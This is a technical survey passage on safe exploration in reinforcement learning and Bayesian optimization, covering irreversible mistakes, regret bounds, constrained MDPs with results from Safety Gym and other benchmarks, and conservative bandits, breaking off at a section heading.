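# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning and Bayesian optimization when one mistake is final

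## Why learning by trial breaks down when a mistake is final

Safe exploration is a branch of machine learning that deals with systems that learn by trial when some trials can do irreversible damage. It draws on reinforcement learning and Bayesian optimization. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In Bayesian optimization, a program searches for the best settings of a machine or process, using a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next setting to test. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defined safe reinforcement learning as learning to maximize expected reward in problems where performance must stay reasonable, or safety constraints must hold, during learning, deployment or both. Safe exploration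 concerns the learning phase. A trial means trying one action or setting on the real system and observing the result. A catastrophe is a harm that no later action can repair or offset.

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) tuned the position controller of a small drone, the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. Two adjustable numbers, called gains, set how strongly the drone tilts in response to its distance from the target and to its own speed. In each trial, the drone had five seconds to shift its position by one metre, and tracking error and control effort lowered the score. The researchers had 10,000 pairs of gains to choose from and knew that one pair, (−0.4, −0.4), flew poorly but stably. An ordinary Bayesian optimization algorithm would begin where its model is least certain, at (0.1, 0.1), which makes the drone unstable.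 The safe algorithm they used began close to the known pair and spread outwards as results came in. Within 30 trials it found gains that gave a fast, smooth response, and none of the 30 scored below the safety threshold.

### Bandits, Markov decision processes and regret

Any learner of this kind has to divide its trials between exploration, which gathers information, and exploitation, which uses the best option found so far. The simplest model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. The learner has a set of actions ("arms") with unknown average rewards. In each round it picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. In the drone's case, each pair of gains is an arm. In this model, every arm remains available in the next round, whatever happened in the last one. A drone destroyed in a crash, however, can't try another pair of gains.

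A Markov decision process, or MDP, describes a learner whose actions change its situation. In the notation of *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026), it consists of states *S*, actions *A*, a probability *P*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) of moving to state *s*′ after action *a* in state *s*, a reward *r*(*s*, *a*), and a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight. While the drone is in flight, its state is its position, speed, pitch and angular velocity, and its action is the tilt the controller requests. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, so the two-gain controller is a policy. The value of a policy at a state is the discounted reward it collects on average, starting from that state.

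Theorists grade learners by regret, the reward lost while learning compared with some reference. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, use a standard form:

Regret(*T*) = *T* · *g*\* − (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_T),

where *g*\* is the best long-run average reward that any policy can reach. If the best policy earns 1 per step and the learner has earned 930 after 1,000 steps, its regret is 70. A good algorithm has sublinear regret, which means that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as *T* grows.

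Many algorithms explore through optimism. UCRL, which Fruit and colleagues set out to improve, assigns the highest possible reward to every state it has never visited, which leads it to seek out unfamiliar states. If one of these states turns out to be bad, the algorithm stops seeking it out and has lost little. García and Fernández observed that most exploration methods are "blind to the risk of actions".

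### How standard theory assumes the danger away

Optimism makes sense when a learner can make up for any error later, and the standard theorems cover only such cases. Bandit theorems usually guarantee this by assuming bounded rewards. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, one bad pull adds at most 1 to the regret, which becomes negligible when averaged over a long run of good pulls. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, show that in a model where rewards can be arbitrarily negative, a single careless first action can make the expected regret infinite.

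Theorists who study MDPs often assume resets, meaning that the learner returns to the start after each episode, whatever state it ended in. This assumption holds for simulators and board games but not for a helicopter.

Another common assumption is ergodicity. An environment is ergodic if the learner can get from every state to every other state by some policy. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) informally describes this as a world where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Moldovan and Abbeel complained that authors present ergodicity as a harmless technical condition although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. A robot helicopter, for example, cannot recover on its own after crashing. Much of the literature calls this property "communicating", and *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) cites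 a stricter textbook definition of ergodicity, under which every deterministic policy must settle into a single recurrent class of states. The weaker sense matters here. Regret bounds commonly grow with the diameter *D*, which is the expected travel time between the two states that are farthest apart, using the fastest policy. One bound in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) grows with the cube of *D*. A single state with no exit makes *D* infinite, so such a bound no longer limits regret.

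Fruit and colleagues extended the theory beyond communicating MDPs, but their extension gives no protection from traps. Their algorithm handles states the learner can never reach, such as physically impossible combinations of position and speed, but they still assume that the learner can return to its starting state from every state it can reach.

The least visible way around the problem of final mistakes is to change what regret measures. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (2020) defines it as the sum over time of *V*\*(*s*_t) − *V*^π(*s*_t), which is the best value attainable from the learner's current state minus the value its own policy attains from there. After a crash both values are equally low, so the learner incurs no further regret. The paper acknowledges that an agent may enter bad states in its first few steps with no restart to free it. Asymptotic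 optimality, which Lattimore and Hutter studied for very general environments in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), has the same property. It requires only that the learner's policy eventually do as well as the best policy from wherever the learner has ended up. By this standard, as *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) points out, an agent that destroys itself on the first step and receives zero reward ever after is optimal. The paper still defends the criterion, because no agent can guarantee bounded regret across environments with many different traps. That is a fair mathematical defence, but meeting the criterion does not help a drone's owner avoid a crash.

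Averages can mislead even when the learner knows all the odds. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps, with a 1% chance per trip that someone in a crowd destroys the robot, while a safe detour takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip, compared with 80 for the detour. But a robot that always takes the direct route completes 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, for a total of about 8,900 points. A robot that always takes the detour passes that total on its 112th trip and continues to earn points.

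### The Heaven or Hell problem

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use a very small example in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* to show the problem a learner faces without any of these assumptions. The learner starts in a state with two actions, neither of which it has tried. One leads to Heaven, a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to Hell, which gives 0 at every step. The learner can never leave either state.

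No learner can guarantee low regret here. Suppose that in world A the first action leads to Heaven and the second to Hell, and that in world B they are swapped. The learner has no observations before its first move, so it must behave identically in both worlds. If it picks the first action with probability *p*, it lands in Hell with probability 1 − *p* in world A and *p* in world B, and at least one of these numbers is a half or more. In Hell it misses a reward of 1 at every step after the first, so its regret over *T* steps is *T* − 1. In at least one of the worlds, its expected regret is therefore at least (*T* − 1)/2, a bound that grows in proportion to *T*. Cleverer computation doesn't help, because the learner has no data until it has made the choice, and by then the data are useless. With resets, the learner could try each action once and lose only a single episode.

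The example of the two unmarked doors shows why a learner needs information from outside the learning process. A guarantee that covers every possible environment has to cover both worlds, so only information that rules one of them out, or makes it unlikely, can help. People facing real choices usually have some information of this kind, because they have some idea what is behind each door.

Plaut and colleagues sort the available assumptions into three sources:

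- Recoverability: no error is final, or the analysis ignores errors already made. Resets, ergodicity and regret measured from the current state all belong here.
- Prior knowledge: the learner has facts about danger before it starts, such as the exact safety constraint or a policy known to be safe.
- Help: a mentor, meaning a trusted person or system, shows the learner what to do when asked.

In practice, people combine these approaches. The drone started with two pieces of prior knowledge, a seed set (the points known to be safe before learning starts) containing one pair of gains and an assumption about how quickly performance changes between neighbouring pairs. The mentor theorems of Plaut and colleagues also need a similar assumption, so that advice about one state can be applied to similar ones.

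### Four meanings of "safe"

Results in this field are hard to compare unless one first asks what each author means by "safe". There are four main meanings.

- Low expected harm: the policy's total cost, where cost is a number that counts harm, must stay below a limit on average, so that a rare disaster is acceptable if it is rare enough.
- Cumulative reward above a floor: the learner's total so far must never drop below, say, 90% of what a default policy would have earned, which allows a bad trial once enough good ones have paid for it.
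- Every trial safe with high probability: with probability at least 1 − δ, no trial in the entire run falls below the safety threshold *h*, which is the form of the theorem in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016).
- Every trial safe with certainty: no step may break the limit, whatever chance does, as with the torque limits that Kushwaha and colleagues cite, where a robot arm that exceeds its limit once may suffer irreversible damage.

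A learner can satisfy one of these conditions and fail another. A policy that destroys one drone in every thousand flights may meet a limit on expected harm, but over ten thousand flights it will almost surely violate the third and fourth conditions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that sublinear regret lets the total number of mistakes grow without limit as long as the average falls. When each mistake could be a catastrophe, the total has to go to zero.

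### Smoothness, or how one trial can vouch for the next

To certify a setting before trying it, a learner must be able to infer something about it from settings already tried. The usual basis is smoothness: similar settings give similar results. The plainest version uses a Lipschitz constant *L*, an upper limit on how fast a function can change per unit of distance:

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ *L* · |*x* − *x*′|.

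Suppose a drone has a single gain, the safety threshold *h* is 4, and a trial at gain −0.40 scores exactly 10 (the numbers are invented). The margin, the distance between the score and the threshold, is 6. If the score can fall by at most *L* = 50 per unit of gain, every gain within 6/50 = 0.12 of the tested one is safe. The learner can then try −0.30, where the score cannot be lower than 5. If that trial scores 12, the margin there is 8 and the certified range extends to −0.14. The safe set, the points the algorithm has certified so far, grows this way from trial to trial. These guarantees hold only if *L* is large enough. If the true constant were 100, the score at −0.30 could be 0, and the trial could crash the drone.

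A Gaussian process replaces the hard limit with a statistical estimate. It treats the scores at different settings as correlated random quantities, and a kernel (a measure of similarity) determines how fast the correlation fades with distance. For every setting it gives a prediction μ and a standard deviation σ. Suppose the prediction before any trial is 0 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 10, and the same noise-free trial at −0.40 scores 10. At a setting whose correlation with the tested one is ρ, the formulas reduce to μ = 10ρ and σ = 10√(1 − ρ²). Very close by, where ρ = 0.98, the prediction is 9.8 and σ is about 2. The lower bound, two standard deviations below the prediction, is 5.8, which is above the threshold, so the algorithm can certify the setting. Further out, where ρ = 0.9, the prediction is 9, but σ is 4.4 and the lower bound is only 0.3, so the algorithm can't certify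 the setting yet.

Berkenkamp and colleagues used this two-standard-deviation rule. They also noted that a kernel allowing performance to change quickly over short distances lowers the risk of crossing the threshold but requires more trials.

A learner can infer little from smoothness about situations far from those it knows. Liaw and Plaut prove this for a learner that can either act or abstain, where abstaining always gives a reward of 0 and reveals nothing. Suppose every situation it meets is at distance *T* from the familiar one, where *T* is also the number of rounds. The reward for acting might be 1 everywhere, or it might be 1 in the familiar situation and fall by *L* for each unit of distance. Both possibilities satisfy the Lipschitz condition and fit everything the learner knows. Acting even once risks a loss of *LT* − 1, while always abstaining may forgo a total reward of *T*. This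 is Heaven or Hell with a safe action added, and no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

Researchers have built six main approaches on these foundations. One uses constrained MDPs to limit total expected harm. Another is never to perform much worse than a known default. A third is to test only points certified as safe, as in the drone experiment. More recently, *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) takes this approach by confining the agent to states that confidence bounds certify as safe. The other three keep a way back to a safe state at all times, block dangerous actions with a model-based filter, or leave the dangerous trials to a mentor. Proponents disagree about how far a single step may go beyond what has been tested, and whether anyone can know *L*, the kernel or the seed set before the first trial. They also disagree about how small risks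 add up across thousands of trials, and how much of this work applies to general-purpose AI agents.

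## Limiting total expected harm: constrained Markov decision processes

The most common approach in safe reinforcement learning adds up harm over time and caps the expected total. This suits much of the harm that machines do, such as a delivery robot scuffing walls or a warehouse vehicle wearing out its brakes. Operators can decide how much of this damage they will accept in a month, but to accept none they would have to switch the machine off.

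Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made the fullest case for keeping such a limit separate from the reward. If harm is instead subtracted from the reward as a penalty, the designer has to guess the penalty's weight, because no formula converts a limit on harm into a weight before training. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, showed that the result can depend heavily on this guess. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a circle and penalized it for leaving a safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot strayed outside the zone far too much, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

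Ray and colleagues add that below a certain level of harm, further reductions usually no longer make a system meaningfully safer. A cap can be set directly at that level. A cost function for striking people can also be reused from one job to the next, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another. They reject the rule that an agent must always be able to undo its actions, because the rule forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones.

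### The constrained problem and its solution

Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* gave the approach its standard form. A constrained MDP is an MDP with a second signal, the cost *c*(*s*, *a*), and a cap *d*. Write *J*(π) for the expected discounted total reward of a policy π and *J*_c(π) for its expected discounted total cost. The problem is to

maximize *J*(π) subject to *J*_c(π) ≤ *d*.

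If the states and actions are finite in number and the transition probabilities are known, a computer can solve this exactly. As Kushwaha and colleagues explain, the method is to search for visit frequencies instead of searching for a policy directly. Let *x*(*s*, *a*) be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. Reward and cost are then simple weighted sums, and the problem becomes a linear program:

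maximize Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) *r*(*s*, *a*)

subject to Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) *c*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *d*, *x*(*s*, *a*) ≥ 0, and, for every state *s*,

Σ_a *x*(*s*, *a*) = *μ*₀(*s*) + γ Σ *P*(*s*|*s*′, *a*′) *x*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *μ*₀(*s*) is the probability of starting in *s* and the last sum runs over all *s*′ and *a*′. The last condition is bookkeeping: visits to a state must equal starts there plus arrivals from elsewhere. To read off the policy, choose each action in a state in proportion to its *x*.

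Large problems need another method, the Lagrangian, which puts a price λ ≥ 0 on each unit of cost:

*L*(π, λ) = *J*(π) − λ (*J*_c(π) − *d*).

At a fixed price this is an ordinary MDP with reward *r* − λ*c*, which standard algorithms can handle. After each round the learner adjusts the price by

λ ← max(0, λ + α (*J*_c(π) − *d*)),

where α is a small step size. The price rises when the policy's cost is above the cap and falls when it is below. Algorithms that alternate between improving the policy and adjusting the price are called primal-dual.

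Suppose a courier robot can follow one of two policies (the numbers are invented). The careful policy earns 40 per episode at a cost of 5, the fast policy earns 100 at a cost of 45, and the cap on expected cost is 25. If the robot picks the fast policy with probability *p* before each episode, its expected cost is 5 + 40*p*, which stays within the cap up to *p* = ½. The best permitted policy therefore picks each with equal probability and earns 70 on average. An ordinary finite MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained one may not. Wei (2026) attributes this to the lack of an optimality Bellman equation, the recursion that lets an ordinary learner find the best action in each state, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy AI*.

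The right penalty in this example is 1.5 per unit of cost, because the fast policy earns 60 more for 40 more units of cost. After subtracting this penalty, both policies are worth 32.5, so they are equally good for the learner.

### Why learning breaks the cap

Finding that price by trial can lead the learner to break the cap repeatedly. Suppose the courier starts with a price of 0, raises it by 0.01 for every unit of cost above the cap, lowers it at the same rate below the cap, and always runs the policy that is better at the current price. The fast policy costs 20 more than the cap, so the price rises by 0.2 per episode. After eight fast episodes it reaches 1.6 and the careful policy becomes the better one. That policy costs 20 less than the cap, so the price drops to 1.4 and the fast policy is better again. The two then alternate forever. The average cost approaches 25, in line with the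 theory, but every second episode runs a policy that breaks the cap.

In practice, learning algorithms change their policies gradually, but they go through much the same cycle. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) describes how the penalty weight on harm falls once a policy meets the cap, so the reward dominates the next updates and may push the policy back over the cap.

Achiam and colleagues note that primal-dual theory guarantees that the policy keeps within the cap only at convergence. On their easiest tasks, a high initial penalty weight of 1,000 kept costs within the cap but could substantially reduce the reward. Early caution also does not protect against skills learned later. Their four-legged robot, trained by a primal-dual method, roughly kept to its cap until about iteration 350. Then it learned to run, and its costs rose faster than the penalty weight could adjust.

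### Constrained Policy Optimization and Safety Gym

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep expected total cost under the cap at every update. CPO collects episodes with the current policy and uses them to estimate how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost. It then picks the change with the highest estimated reward among those that keep estimated cost under the cap and keep the new policy within a set distance η of the old one, measured by how differently the two choose actions. CPO recalculates the weight on cost (the Lagrange multiplier) from scratch at each update, so the weight doesn't lag behind changes in the policy. If a policy does exceed the cap, the next update can aim only to lower cost.

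The accompanying theorem limits the cost of the new policy:

*J*_c(π_new) ≤ *d* + √(2η) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which expected cost changes when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses the rest. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, cost can exceed the cap by up to about 1,400 times ε, which is a weak guarantee unless ε is tiny. Experiments gave better evidence for CPO, with cost following the cap almost exactly in the two simplest tasks and staying close to it in the others.

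CPO did less well on a broader test, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated tasks in which robots drive to goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. Each episode has a new random layout, and each step of unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost. Ray and colleagues compared algorithms on its 18 constrained tasks, scaling the results so that PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs, scores 1 on every measure.

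| Method | Reward at the end of training | Cost above the cap at the end | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian price | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian price | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO removed only about 40% of the excess cost. The two Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of it but lost between two thirds and three quarters of the reward. Ray and colleagues, one of whom had led the work on CPO, called the result surprising. They recommended measuring safety during learning by the cost rate, shown in the last column, but acknowledged that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a steady one.

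None of the harm in these tasks is final. The hazards are circles on the floor that a robot can drive through, and the episode continues afterwards. The same is true of much of *Safety Gymnasium*, the suite's 2023 successor. According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), costs there come from touching or displacing hazards, leaving safe regions and exceeding speed limits. These benchmarks measure how well a learner limits repairable harm.

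### Results from 2025 and 2026

By that standard the methods have improved, though unevenly. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that two established methods, PCPO and IPO, earned good rewards on Safety Gymnasium but found no policy within the cap of 25. Liu, Zhang and Cong tested a common primal-dual method, SAC-Lag, on one of the suite's navigation tasks with the same cap. Its final policies had a mean cost of 21.3 per episode with a standard deviation of 24.4, so some episodes cost about twice the cap. Their own method samples small changes to each action during training and shifts the policy towards those with a lower predicted excess. It cut the mean to 12.6 and the standard deviation to 16.7.

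In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison, testing seven methods that account for costs on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, with 500 million training steps per run. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier ended within the cost cap of 25 in 96% of the 24 cases, more often than any other method, but it had the highest reward among the compliant methods in only 2. P3O had the highest reward most often, in 8 cases, and met the cap in 71%. The final scores don't show whether a method exceeded the cap during training, but Tomilin and colleagues tracked this for four methods on one task, in which a humanoid robot must obey a speed limit. All four ended within the cap, but three had exceeded it earlier, and P3O's average overshoot was larger than the cap itself.

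Results in driving were less favourable. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained PPO with a Lagrangian penalty in a driving simulator, again with a cap of 25, and counted the test episodes with a total cost above 100. These made up 14.0% of episodes in light traffic, 26.0% in medium traffic and 31.6% in dense traffic. In dense traffic those episodes alone bring the average cost above 31, so the policies exceeded even the cap on the average. Adding a reward bonus from a model that scores camera images reduced the share in dense traffic to 19.4% but raised it to 32.7% in light traffic. Part of the improvement may have come from cars that hardly drove, since 28.6% of dense-traffic episodes with the bonus had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% without it.

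### Algorithms that keep the cap in every episode

Theorists have shown that a learner can, in principle, stay within the cap from the first episode, but not every paper on "hard constraints" guarantees this. In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024), Stradi and colleagues point out that the literature uses the term for three different guarantees: the total excess grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the total excess stays below a constant, or no episode's policy exceeds the cap.

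Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, achieved the last of these with an algorithm called OptPess-LP. It starts from a policy known to be strictly safe, meaning that its expected cost *c*₀ is below the cap *d* by some slack Δ = *d* − *c*₀. The algorithm makes a pessimistic cost estimate for each action in each state by adding an allowance for uncertainty to the average cost observed so far. The allowance shrinks as 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of times the learner has tried the action in that state. The learner repeats the known policy until that policy's pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between *c*₀ and *d*. From then on it runs whichever policy could plausibly earn the most among those with a pessimistic cost of at most *d*.

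With probability at least 1 − δ, no episode's policy exceeds the cap, and the regret over *T* episodes grows in proportion to √*T*/Δ. Most earlier algorithms with regret guarantees also allowed the total excess over the cap to grow with √*T*.

The constants are very large, however. For a small problem with 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode, a slack of 2 and a failure probability of 5%, the formula's allowance is (1 + 10 · 20) · √(*Z*/*N*), where *Z* is a logarithmic term of about 34. The learner can leave the known policy once ten of these allowances add up to less than 1. Even if the known policy goes through the same ten steps every time, that takes about 140 million episodes.

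Stradi and colleagues' algorithm, S-OPS, starts exploring sooner because it mixes policies. Before each episode it finds a promising candidate and computes the candidate's pessimistic cost *w*. If *w* is above the cap, it runs the known safe policy with probability

*q* = (*w* − *d*)/(*w* − *c*₀)

and the candidate otherwise. In the courier example, with a cap of 25 and a careful policy that costs 5, a candidate with a pessimistic cost of 65 gives *q* = 40/60. The robot tries the candidate in one episode out of three, and the expected cost, counting the coin toss, is exactly 25. If the careful policy cost 23, the robot could try the candidate only once in 21 episodes.

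A known policy with little slack therefore makes learning slow. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, sped up learning by having the learner first look for a safe policy with more slack. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, explores by the same mixing rule until it has certified a policy with at least half of ρ, the largest slack that any policy can have. It then runs S-OPS with that policy as the new fallback. Its regret is of order √*T*/ρ + 1/(Δρ). With a million episodes, Δ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the regret is 11,000, compared with 100,000 for S-OPS alone, leaving out constants and logarithms.

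Zuo and Stradi also proved that no algorithm with the same safety guarantee can improve on this dependence on *T*, Δ and ρ, apart from logarithmic factors. Part of the proof resembles the Heaven or Hell problem. Two attractive actions have unknown costs, and swapping the costs produces a second world that the learner can't at first distinguish from the original. A policy that is safe in both worlds can give the two actions a combined probability of only about Δ/ρ, so the learner gathers evidence slowly. It needs on the order of 1/(Δρ) episodes to tell the worlds apart, and this number grows without limit as the slack shrinks to zero.

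The guarantees are weaker without a known safe policy. A second algorithm by Liu, Zhou and colleagues needs to know only that a strictly safe policy exists and how much expected harm it causes. The algorithm keeps the total excess over the harm limit below a constant, but this total lets cautious episodes offset harmful ones. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), any episode in the initial estimation phase may be unsafe, and there is zero violation after that phase. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), "zero violation" describes the policy that the learner returns at the end. Halving the largest margin by which a policy can stay under the limit quadruples that paper's bound on the number of episodes.

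The algorithms that keep the cap in every episode need three things:

- A strictly safe policy at the start, with a known upper limit on its expected cost.
- Resets. If the robot is destroyed, the model simply supplies another for the next episode.
- Observed costs. The learner has to see what each action cost, and the number has to measure the harm that matters. In common driving benchmarks, as Tetteh and Fleming note, the cost appears only at the moment of collision, so the learner finds out about collisions by having them.

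Critics of constrained learning argue that a designer who can write down the wrong reward can also write down the wrong cost, in which case the cap only moves the problem from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues reply that a system can learn costs from human judgments, just as it can learn rewards. That addresses the worry about hand-written rules, but the learned cost still has to be right before the dangerous trial.

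### Rare catastrophes under an average cap

The main objection to this approach is that a cap on expected cost permits a rare catastrophe. Suppose an operator assigns a cost of 1,000 to a destroyed drone and sets the cap at 25 per flight. A policy that destroys one drone in every 50 flights, and does no other harm, has an expected cost of 20 and satisfies the constraint. The zero-violation algorithms are open to the same objection. When S-OPS tries a candidate policy in one episode out of three, choosing at random keeps the expected cost within the cap, but in the episode where the robot follows the candidate, its expected cost may be far above the cap.

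One reply is to tighten the cap. If a destroyed drone has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the cap limits the probability of destruction per flight, and in principle the operator can set it at one in a million. But a policy that destroys a drone once in a thousand flights still has a 37% chance of completing its first thousand without a crash, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that a policy meets a one-in-a-million limit. Even a correct limit applies to one episode at a time, and the risk accumulates over many. Tight caps also reduce performance. Tomilin and colleagues found that lowering the cap from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it to 35 increased it.

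Others apply the cap to the bad outcomes, and Ray and colleagues mention two ways to do this. A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds some level. A constraint on conditional value at risk limits the average cost of the worst episodes, say the worst 10%. Suppose the courier's two policies always cost exactly 5 and 45. The fair coin toss then violates the second constraint, because the worst 10% of its episodes all cost 45. To bring that average down to 25, the robot can use the fast policy in only 5% of episodes, which reduces its expected reward from 70 to 43. These constraints rule out the courier's gamble, but they still allow some probability of disaster, and a learner has few observations from which to estimate the worst cases.

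The strictest formulations drop the average. Under step-wise constraints, as in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), a low cost at one step cannot offset a high cost at another, although that paper's algorithm still permits violations while it explores. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the cost budget with a constraint on survival. Sootla and colleagues introduced Sauté RL in 2022 to find policies that stay within the budget with probability one. It adds the remaining budget to the state, so the policy can take less risk as the budget runs down.

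In tests by Tomilin and colleagues, PPO with Sauté's method ended with an average cost within the cap in only 25% of cases, compared with 12% for PPO without a constraint. On most tasks it behaved much like the unconstrained version. Sauté's stricter aim also applies only to the policy it is trying to find, not to the learning process. A learner that does not yet know which actions are costly has to use some of the budget to find out, and knowing the remaining budget does not help if the first costly action destroys the robot.

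## Never falling far behind a known default: conservative bandits

In a conservative bandit the learner also has a budget, but it has to build up the budget before using it. It does this by following the default, or baseline, which is an existing way of working with a known record. The approach suits an organisation that has such a default and suspects that a better option exists. The learner may try other options as long as its running total of reward stays above a fixed fraction, 1 − α, of what the default would have earned by the same point.

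Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, illustrate the problem with a fictional company, Zonlex, that earns money from clicks on its website. The manager wants to look for a more profitable design but can't afford to fall more than 10% behind current revenue at any point, because the company needs the cash to operate. An ordinary bandit algorithm experiments heavily at the start and could ruin Zonlex long before a better design paid off. Earlier algorithms by Tor Lattimore limited the loss against a default only over the whole run, which would not help the manager.

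### Earning a budget

Call the default arm 0 and the alternatives arms 1 to *K*. Write μ₀ for the default's average reward and *m*_s for the average reward of whichever arm the learner plays in round *s*. The budget after *t* rounds is

*Z*_t = (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*_t) − (1 − α) · μ₀ · *t*,

and the constraint is that *Z*_t ≥ 0 in every round. A default round adds μ₀ − (1 − α)μ₀ = αμ₀ to the budget. An arm whose average is below (1 − α)μ₀ uses some of it up.

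Suppose the default earns a reward of 0.5 per round and α is 0.1. The floor then rises by 0.45 per round, so each default round adds 0.05 to the budget. An untried arm may return no reward, in which case playing it reduces the budget by 0.45. One trial therefore requires nine default rounds. The default's reward cancels out, so a trial always requires (1 − α)/α default rounds.

*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2020) turns this rule into an algorithm, GenCB. It adds up the rewards the learner has received and allows a trial only if the total would stay above the floor even if the trial's reward were zero. In the example, the first trial comes in round 10. If its reward is zero, the budget returns to zero and the learner needs nine more default rounds. If its reward is 0.6, the budget rises to 0.6 and the learner can try again at once. The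 floor holds with certainty as long as no reward is ever negative and the default gives a known, constant reward.

Exploration becomes rarer as α shrinks, and at α = 0 the learner can never try an arm that might yield less reward than the default. For each trial, the learner must play the default for 99 rounds at α = 0.01 and 999 rounds at α = 0.001. At α = 0.0001, a run of 10,000 rounds allows only one trial, in the last round, when it is too late to use the result.

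### Conservative UCB and BudgetFirst

Wu and colleagues built their main algorithm, Conservative UCB, on a standard bandit algorithm called UCB (for "upper confidence bound"). UCB keeps an interval for each arm that very probably contains the arm's true average, and it always plays the arm whose interval reaches highest. Conservative UCB adds a check before each play:

1. Update the interval of every arm. The intervals narrow as the learner plays the arms, and their lower ends never go below 0.
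2. Pick the arm with the highest upper end.
3. Work out the worst-case budget if the learner plays this arm. Every past play of an alternative, and the proposed one, counts at the lower end of its arm's interval, and default rounds count at μ₀.
4. Play the arm if the worst-case budget is zero or more. Otherwise play the default.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the constraint holds in every round, and the regret over *n* rounds is at most of order

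√(*nKL*) + *KL*/(αμ₀),

where *L* is a logarithmic term. The first part is the regret of ordinary UCB, and the second is the price of the constraint.

Wu and colleagues call the obvious alternative BudgetFirst. The learner plays the default until its budget covers the largest loss UCB could incur over the whole run, then switches to UCB permanently. By their analysis, its regret is of order √(*Kn*)/(αμ₀), so the constraint multiplies the regret instead of adding to it. Leaving out constants and logarithms, with four alternatives, a million rounds, μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, BudgetFirst plays the default 40,000 times before trying any alternative, and its regret is about 40,000, compared with 2,080 for Conservative UCB.

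No algorithm can avoid the added penalty altogether. Wu and colleagues proved that, for some set of arms, any learner that respects the floor has regret at least on the order of the larger of √(*Kn*) and *K*/(αμ₀). The bound holds even if the total only has to be above the floor in the last round.

BudgetFirst's poor showing, however, came partly from a loose calculation, as Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, later showed. Suppose UCB's regret after *t* rounds is at most *C*√*t*, and the best arm beats the default by Δ₀ per round. UCB then falls behind the floor by at most

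*C*√*t* − (αμ₀ + Δ₀) · *t*.

This shortfall grows to a peak of *C*²/(4(αμ₀ + Δ₀)), however long the run lasts, and then turns into a surplus. With *C* = 2 and Δ₀ = 0.1, the peak in the example is 6.7, which about 133 default rounds can cover. A learner that saves only this much has the best possible order of regret. Unlike Conservative UCB, though, it has to know Δ₀, how much better the best arm is than the default, and it can't know this before exploring.

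Yang and colleagues also refined the extra regret caused by the constraint to *K*Δ₀/(αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)), with upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors. This extra regret vanishes as Δ₀ approaches zero, because playing a default that is nearly the best arm adds almost no regret.

### Why the learner saves too much

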